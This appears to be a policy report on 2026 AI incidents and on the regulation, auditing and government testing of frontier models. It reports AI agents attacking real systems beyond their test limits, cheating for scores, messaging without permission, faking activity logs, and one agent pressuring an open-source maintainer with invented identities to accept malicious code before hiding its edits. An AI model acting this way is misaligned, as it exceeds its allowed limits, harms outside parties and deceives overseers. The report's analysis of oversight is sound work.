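Mexico Business News reports that the three Claude models made the opposite mistake, taking real computer systems for simulated ones. According to Anews, one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, continued even after suspecting that it had reached a real company, while Google's model stopped. The models' behaviour depended partly on whether they thought the systems were real, which testers can't observe directly.

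A government that runs its own tests still faces these problems. OpenAI reports that its models went beyond the intended limits in several tests run by outsiders, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute. Some tests also need access that only the company can give, such as access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Still, even a limited independent test can reveal dangers that the company has missed or played down.

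### Why the systems behave as they do

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it fails they can usually find the instruction responsible. With an AI model, developers choose the general structure, the data and the training goals, and the training process then sets the model's parameters. Developers can read every parameter, but they can't use them to fully explain why the model gave one answer and not another.

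Researchers can identify some of the patterns inside models and sometimes trace how these affect an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning, which helps, although this text may leave out things that influenced the result. These methods can explain parts of a model's behaviour, but they don't yet let developers reliably predict what a model will do in an untested situation.

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much investigators can explain about the behavior of AI agents. The company had the agents' written reasoning, records of their actions and their training history, and it spent more than five weeks on the work. It identified four patterns behind the attack: the agents tried to get good scores by cheating, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

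OpenAI could also partly explain where these habits came from. During one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files or probe the system became more common, and training rewarded them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the later attack. It believes the unauthorised messages began because it had trained models to work together on other tasks. These explanations are plausible, and OpenAI is best placed to give them, but they are still partly guesses.

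The agents' written reasoning is similarly incomplete. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but that it still needed a solution. This shows that the model had recognized the objection, but doesn't explain why it overrode it.

Companies can't close this gap by disclosing more, because they don't fully understand their models either. A government can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and run and examine it for as long as it likes, but it will still lack a full explanation of the model's behaviour, because the released files don't contain one. Openness is still useful because it lets more people look for that explanation.

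This weakens the claim by Bremmer and Suleyman that the companies alone understand most of what they are creating. The companies have a real advantage over governments because they know which systems they have and what those systems have done so far. But they cannot explain the systems, which makes them less able to promise a government that a model is safe or to rely on the model themselves.

### What US senators heard about AI

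Legislators depend on advisers, reports and witnesses to understand AI models rather than studying the models directly, so it matters who appears before them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted passages of the testimony by theme.

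Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems couldn't do this. Leach argues that senators often dropped such qualifications. For example, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

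Another idea was that nobody can stop AI. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The remaining idea, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and must stay ahead of China. Witnesses used this idea to argue for light regulation. For example, IBM's Christina Montgomery recommended rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Such rules might not cover a powerful model until someone put it to a regulated use.

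Leach concludes that the industry shaped what senators believed, but her evidence is mixed. Booker spoke about the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have borrowed the image from him. The most extravagant claim came from a professor, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and had also signed a call to pause AI development. When Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause, he may have been making a political forecast, which has largely proved right so far, without believing a pause was impossible.

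Her description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry also needs care. In one place, she says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her own list contains 21 names. She classes eight of those as purely from the industry. Five more have some present or past connection to it, including critics such as the former OpenAI employee William Saunders. The industry's share of the list was therefore between 38 and 62 per cent, depending on how many of those five are counted.

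The study is better evidence of what senators said than of what they understood, because they may know more than they say in public. Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't measure how common each idea was, and the hearings are more than two years old. Still, they show how much a legislature can depend on the companies it hopes to regulate, even for an idea of what regulation could achieve.

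### Must a regulator know as much as the maker?

Regulators nearly always know less than the companies they oversee. A drug company knows its medicine better than the officials who approve it, and an aircraft maker knows its planes better than the inspectors. Leach cites the media scholar Nathan Schneider's warning that the industry gains too much influence when people believe that only those who fully understand a technology can regulate it. Governments regulate medicines without understanding them completely, and doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full explanation of how they work.

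The reply is right that regulators don't always need an explanation. They can approve a drug without knowing how it works if trials show that patients who take it do better than those who don't. An AI regulator could likewise accept a model that nobody can fully explain, given equally good evidence of how the model behaves. But regulators of medicines and aircraft can get evidence that AI regulators mostly can't.

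Regulators in other dangerous industries get involved earlier. In the United States, a drug company normally has to apply to the government before it gives a new medicine to the first human volunteer, and an experimental aircraft needs official permission to fly. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for several dangerous industries, including drugs, aircraft, pesticides and nuclear reactors, and found that these rules commonly required companies to assess risks, share safety information and limit who could use a product internally. The break-ins of 2026 all happened while companies were training or testing models, a stage at which a drug regulator would already be involved.

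Regulators of medicines also have clearer tests. A trial can count how many patients die or recover, and patients later buy the same drug that researchers tested. An AI model may have thousands of uses, with no single result that counts as success. Unlike a drug, it may be able to detect that it is being tested, and its abilities can change when someone gives it new instructions or tools.

Governments can also learn about aviation accidents more easily than AI incidents, because airlines have to report accidents and government investigators can take the wreckage and the flight recorders. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, independently investigated the Hugging Face attack, but the records they needed belonged to OpenAI. Services Australia learned of its own break-in from an email that OpenAI chose to send. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting, and Kwon told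 the inquiry that OpenAI would support it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Finally, regulators in other industries can draw on many specialists outside the companies, in hospitals, universities and airlines. In AI, Chesterman writes, companies increasingly control the expertise that effective governance depends on. A government can hire some of those experts, but their knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date soon after they leave the company.

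Until 1938, companies in the United States could sell a new medicine without first providing evidence that it was safe. The law changed the year after a poisonous syrup killed about 100 people. Chesterman describes a dilemma, first set out by the technology scholar David Collingridge, that helps to explain such delays. Regulating a technology is easiest when it is new, but that is also when officials know least about the harm it will do.

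## Duties to disclose, report and be tested

Governments have begun to demand some of the information about AI that only the companies have. The mildest rules require a company to publish its safety plans. Stronger ones require it to report accidents, protect employees who raise concerns, admit outside auditors or hand over a model for testing before release. The strongest would let an official order it to halt a dangerous system. In the United States, state laws require plans and reports, and California also protects some employees. Audits and government testing are still voluntary, and powers to order a halt exist only in bills.

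### Published plans and incident reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first American law of its kind. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as large and have extra duties.

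Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law leaves most of the content to the company. For instance, the framework has to describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but the law doesn't require any. But once the framework is public, the state can fine the company for breaking it. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, though it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

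SB 53 also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

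Only the last kind of incident can require a report before anyone has been hurt. The developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

A large developer must also send the same office a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This duty covers only assessments the company has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company has an incentive to assess less if its duty to report depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard. SB 53 reduces this incentive by requiring the company to have and follow a framework that covers internal use, but the company still decides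 how thorough its assessments are.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators rewrote it in March 2026 to resemble California's law, but kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and let a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped planned outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines. Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports, and Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

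The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then assess the risk and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

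### Employees who speak up

It is harder for a company to hide something from a regulator if its staff are free to report it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger or a breach of the law. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

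Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints. They must send anyone who complains monthly updates on the investigation, and show the complaints to directors every quarter. They don't have to show a complaint to a director accused in it.

These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law also protects other staff who report violations. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so an engineer who only notices something strange might not qualify.

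Whistleblower protection helps most when employees know something that managers are concealing, and least when the whole company has failed to understand its own records. The OpenAI team that noticed agents reaching the internet in May 2026 was in roughly that second position, because nobody yet understood what the traffic meant. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a vote.

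### Outside auditors

An external auditor is an outside body that checks a company's safety claims, with access that the company or the law grants. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws on AI auditors that California passed in September 2026. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law to register first. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, take a job where a financial interest would impair their judgement, or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company within the past 12 months.

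SB 813 adds an optional, more demanding licence for "independent verification organisations". Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. The incentive to have one is that a company sued over harm from its model can cite an SB 813 audit in its defence. Under the law, such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and nobody knows yet how much weight courts will give it.

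"We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Companies can still choose to assess themselves, though. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

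#### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September 2026, promising President Trump that they will hire auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump said it lets the companies "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for parts of it (CNA, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will set up controls that stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

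A company can easily hire an auditor in four weeks if there are no requirements for the contract. The White House statement doesn't specify what the auditor may see, who it reports to, or what happens if it finds a serious problem. A company could meet the December deadline with a thorough audit or a superficial one.

The accord at least gives officials something to monitor. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October. The task force has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

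The task force also plans a voluntary system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, will build it. Anthropic would then report its own failures to an official who still calls the company a supply chain risk. That could make any company in a dispute with the government reluctant to report problems, and the system would not legally require it to.

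#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) welcomes such checks but points out that the evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". It defines control as the ability to detect a problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the harm. Embedded evaluators help to detect problems and perhaps to challenge decisions.

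Detection was the main weakness in the incidents of 2026, so an evaluator's help could be valuable. Anthropic had to scan about 141,000 test records to find its models' break-ins, and an evaluator with access to those records might have looked sooner. But an evaluator who sits beside the engineers every day may come to see problems as they do. Britain's Board of Control ran the same risk when the East India Company began to show it early drafts of its letters.

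The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed the limits of access by invitation. Mission Local (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the investigators from METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They produced a detailed account of what the agents did, but could not answer the question a regulator would most want answered, which is whether managers should have stopped the agents earlier.

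Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision also began as an agreement among the banks and only later became law. The same could happen with embedded evaluators. For now, a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can end the arrangement.

### Testing before release and orders to stop

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of AI models. MeriTalk reports that developers may give agencies access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or permit.

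The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, and details of its training and safety tests, before releasing it or substantially changing it. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and could take 30 more. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

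A full 60-day review would last longer than the seven weeks the typical leading model spends in first place. If every company had to wait equally long, their ranking would stay the same, but Chinese competitors would not have to wait. The bill limits the delay by letting a company release its model if the government misses the deadline. If the agency has too few testers, a dangerous model could therefore be released before its review is finished.

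Two other bills would let officials order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes two tests for coverage. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the revenue test applies to each new model separately, the law would not cover a model in its first months on sale, when officials know least about it.

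The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further and would require published frameworks and incident reports nationwide. Restrepo (2026) reports in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the largest developers would have to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could stop a company from using AI to speed up its own research, which a ban on sales or a test before release cannot do.

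### The regimes compared

The three bills have no legal force and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

| Regime | Who is covered | What companies must do, and when | Does internal use count? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in 15 days | Yes, in incident reports and confidential risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
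| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated in the state | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents to a new state office in 72 hours | Yes, in incident reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | Assess risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office, in two to 15 days under the code | Partly; the Act exempts testing before release | Up to 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
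| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (voluntary) | Developers that choose to take part | Give agencies access for up to 30 days before other partners | No | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Hire an auditor by 31 December; have internal standards by 31 January | Yes, through internal controls | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, in tiers by size | Publish a framework; report incidents to the Commerce Department; largest developers hire licensed auditors | Yes | Includes orders to suspend work |
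| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn over $500 million a year | Keep a means of shutdown; report incidents to Homeland Security in 15 days | No, if nobody outside the company is offered the system | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Powerful models that Commerce would define by regulation | Give the NSA access before release, for 30 to 60 days | No | No release until the company acts on the findings, in most cases |

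California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every 13 minutes at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine of 3 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue would be about $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times as much. California's law relies much more on publicity, and on companies' wish to avoid a lawsuit, than on the size of its fines.

### One breach under every regime

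The Hugging Face breach is a good test of these rules because it involved an unreleased model, an internal test and an outside victim. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026 and announced this the next day. The reporting deadlines below are counted from 20 July, as if the rules had covered the breach.

| Regime | Who would have received the report | Latest date | Main reason a report might not be due |
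|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | The breach may not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | New York's new AI office | 23 July | Same as in California |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 25 July | The AI Act exempts testing before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act, had it been law | Department of Homeland Security | 4 August | The bill excludes structured testing |

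#### California, New York and Illinois

Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident clearly don't apply, because nobody died or suffered a known injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. According to reports collected by the AI Incident Database, the agents also compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs, but this doesn't bring the harm close to those thresholds. Only the rule on deceptive models could have required a report.

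Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, questioned whether the incident met each part of that rule. They weren't sure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to finish their task. The law also excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but they thought this exclusion probably didn't apply because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. The hardest requirement to meet was the last, that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

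On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold". METR's report, published later that month, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much better evidence of deception than anyone outside OpenAI had when Snow spoke. It is still unclear whether the breach posed a catastrophic risk. Stealing answers to a test is not a catastrophe, but about 700 agents joined an attack that no human had ordered, and more capable agents could do far more damage in the same way. A reasonable official could have decided either way, though SB 53 leaves the first decision to the company.

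The same reasoning applies in Illinois, because the definition is identical. New York's law had not taken effect, and even if it had, the 72 hours might not have started on 20 July. According to the governor's memo on the original law, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the deadline runs from when a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that took a month to decide whether the breach met the definition would therefore have a month longer to report it.

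#### Europe

The AI Act doesn't apply to the research and testing of a model before its developer puts it on the market. But KQED quotes OpenAI as blaming both GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The exemption fits the pre-release model well, but fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well if OpenAI already offered it in Europe. The code of practice calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days, so OpenAI would plausibly have had to tell the AI Office by 25 July. The Commission could not yet have fined it for failing to report, because its power to do so began in August.

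#### The federal measures

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, but the bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is broader than California's, which exempts only tests designed to produce the deception. The federal bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI could be asked to report if a court decided that the attack stopped being part of the test when the agents left their isolated environment. Broadband Breakfast treats that as an open question, and Congress could settle it by rewording one clause.

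The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report cybersecurity incidents, so it would probably have covered the breach, depending on the final wording. The commerce secretary could also have suspended OpenAI's internal tests, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to show from one theft of test answers. The American AI Security Act would not have helped, because the agents escaped before the NSA would have had to see the unreleased model. The June executive order has the same gap and is voluntary. The White House accord, which the companies signed two months after the breach, does not legally require anyone to report anything.

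#### What a deadline would have changed

A report would not have reached officials much sooner than OpenAI's own announcement, which came one day after the company identified the agents. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal better shows the value of a deadline. OpenAI knew about the break-in by 12 August, so a 15-day deadline would have run out by 27 August, two weeks before the company told the Australian agency.

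Even then, the report would have gone to California. SB 53 lets the state share incident reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the US government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Australia could have not known about an attack on its own health system while officials in Sacramento had a report of it. European law is better on this point. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed agreements to protect it.

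### What enforcement has shown so far

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after it took effect. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, as Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders could make the complaint only because OpenAI had to publish its safety documents, which is some evidence that publication helps. But because the office would not comment, outsiders cannot tell whether the complaint had any effect.

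Incident reports are even harder to assess, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. At the August hearing Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that no frontier company's models had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. The public therefore cannot tell whether a lack of reports means that companies are hiding incidents, that none qualified, or that the definition is too narrow.

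California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Investigators can use general laws against unfair or deceptive business conduct to demand documents even when no AI law required a report. This is slower than a reporting duty, though, because someone has to suspect a problem first.

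Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for records after the attack, mostly without success. They will be better able to get them in January, when Democrats take over the committees and can issue subpoenas. Committees can also use subpoenas to investigate the management decisions that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants the duty to monitor and report to cover models in training or testing if they could break through a third party's security and expose confidential information. That change would cover the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare break-in. It might not cover the agents that took over a German wiki to exchange messages, unless they also reached confidential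 data there.

The proposed change would close the most obvious gap in the law, though critics may be right that the company is asking for rules it can easily meet, after the embarrassment has passed. In September, Newsom ordered state officials to advise him by 16 November on extending incident reports to cases where a company loses control of a model, on stationing auditors inside AI companies, and on a kill switch that the government could verify.

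### Do the rules produce understanding or paperwork?

An incident report under SB 53 has to contain only four things: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. An official who read a report on the Hugging Face breach with only those details would have learned less than a newspaper reader. Arnold and Llerena list what the report could leave out, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long they took to stop, and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warnings.

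Arnold and Llerena propose a brief first notice, a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency, and powers for officials to investigate the most serious cases. New York's new office can write detailed rules, while SB 53 gives California's agency no general power to do so. Arnold and Llerena also want companies to report surprising or dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, because reports required only after 50 deaths would mostly contain what the government already knows. This would produce many more reports, most of them minor, and an office with few technical staff could miss the important ones.

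A fixed computing threshold will also miss more models as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train today could need a ninth of that in two years and fall outside the American laws. California has to review its definitions every year from 2027, but any change would still have to pass the legislature.

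#### Secrets

Reports about unreleased models could help a competitor or a foreign spy. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Only state employees who need the information may see reports on internal use.

A drawback of this protection is that SB 53 expressly lets California pass on incident reports and employee complaints but doesn't list the summaries of internal risk. Those summaries are the most likely source of early warning that a company has a secret lead or a dangerous model, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government needs such information more than any state agency does. Sharing the summaries securely between governments would be safer than publishing them or leaving them in one office.

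#### Auditors who work for the companies

An auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. California's independence rules reduce this danger, especially by banning auditors whose financial interests would affect their judgement. But the company still chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. Gottheimer adds that outside testers can't replace government reviews because they lack the security clearances.

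A regulator could choose the auditor and pay it through a levy on the industry. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of overseeing them, so the money need not come from taxpayers. This would also make the evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI more independent, because a company could not dismiss them for inconvenient findings. The companies would have to give an outsider they had not picked access to their most valuable secrets, which none has offered to do.

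#### Fifty different laws

Trump has called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*, 2026). In December 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Lieu's office replied that only Congress can create a national framework that overrides state laws.

The state laws are fairly uniform so far. California, New York and Illinois use one definition of a reportable incident, and California and New York also share the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that reports everything within 72 hours can satisfy both deadlines. SB 53 also lets California accept a report made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of one made under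 its own. The objection to a patchwork of state laws would be stronger if dozens of states passed laws that required different tests or conflicting safeguards.

A main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is now how far it should override these state rules. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. Trahan has since outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require companies to disclose when AI systems are helping to build new models with little human involvement. A Democratic House could pass it in 2027, but Senate Republicans or the president could still block it.

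## Building expertise and computing power in government

A disclosure law's usefulness depends on how well officials can assess what companies disclose. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. To judge that without relying on OpenAI, the office needed someone who could tell from a technical account whether the agents had deceived the company and how much worse a stronger model might have behaved.

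Public capacity is the staff, expertise, model access and compute that a government itself controls. A government can build it in four increasingly expensive steps: hiring people who understand AI, setting up a laboratory to test models, buying computers to run them on, and training its own frontier model.

### Staff who can judge a report

A small team of experts costs little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Twenty people on that salary would cost £2.9 million a year, about what OpenAI took in every hour in the third quarter of 2026. Such a team could have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during a battle.

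The obvious difficulty is keeping staff. Many people at AISI gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages, and some describe their work there as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Short stays bring in people fresh from the companies, who know things that career officials don't. But an official who hopes to work at Anthropic next year may hesitate to embarrass it. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded and chairs the institute, sold his Anthropic shares after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so requiring everyone to do the same would put off many good candidates.

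Governments also need to listen to the experts they hire. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, employs some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export directive took it offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives her a better chance of being heard, provided the prime minister wants her advice.

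### Laboratories that can test a model

Staff who only read a company's reports can spot a contradiction or a missing test, but they need access to the model to check whether the results are true.

Published figures for the two institutes' budgets differ mainly in what they count. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. Transformer puts it at $15 million by adding half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, and reports that the UK spends almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year. The European Union's AI Office differs from both institutes because it is also a regulator, enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

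| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | roughly 100 | less than a third as many | more than 125 in 2025, for all its work |
| Yearly budget | $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | up to £145,000 below senior level | federal pay scales | EU civil service scales |
| Legal right to test a company's model | none | none | yes, with fines for refusal since August 2026 |

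The best-funded laboratory therefore has no right to demand access to a developer's models. The AI Act gives the European Commission that right if the documents it has demanded from the developer are not enough. The Commission's AI Office has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to say how well it will use them.

AISI has nevertheless learned a lot from testing models by invitation. It has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Its testers took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, then told the company how they had done it so that it could fix the problem. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their most advanced models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. These cases show that a public laboratory can find flaws in a model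 that its developer missed.

The American centre has also done useful work, including developing DualChem with the company Scale AI. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or dangerous purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. The questions are not public, so developers can't train a model to pass the test.

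#### Agents with live internet access

AISI made its most important finding of 2026 by accident. In July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities.

AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used these identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.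 A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

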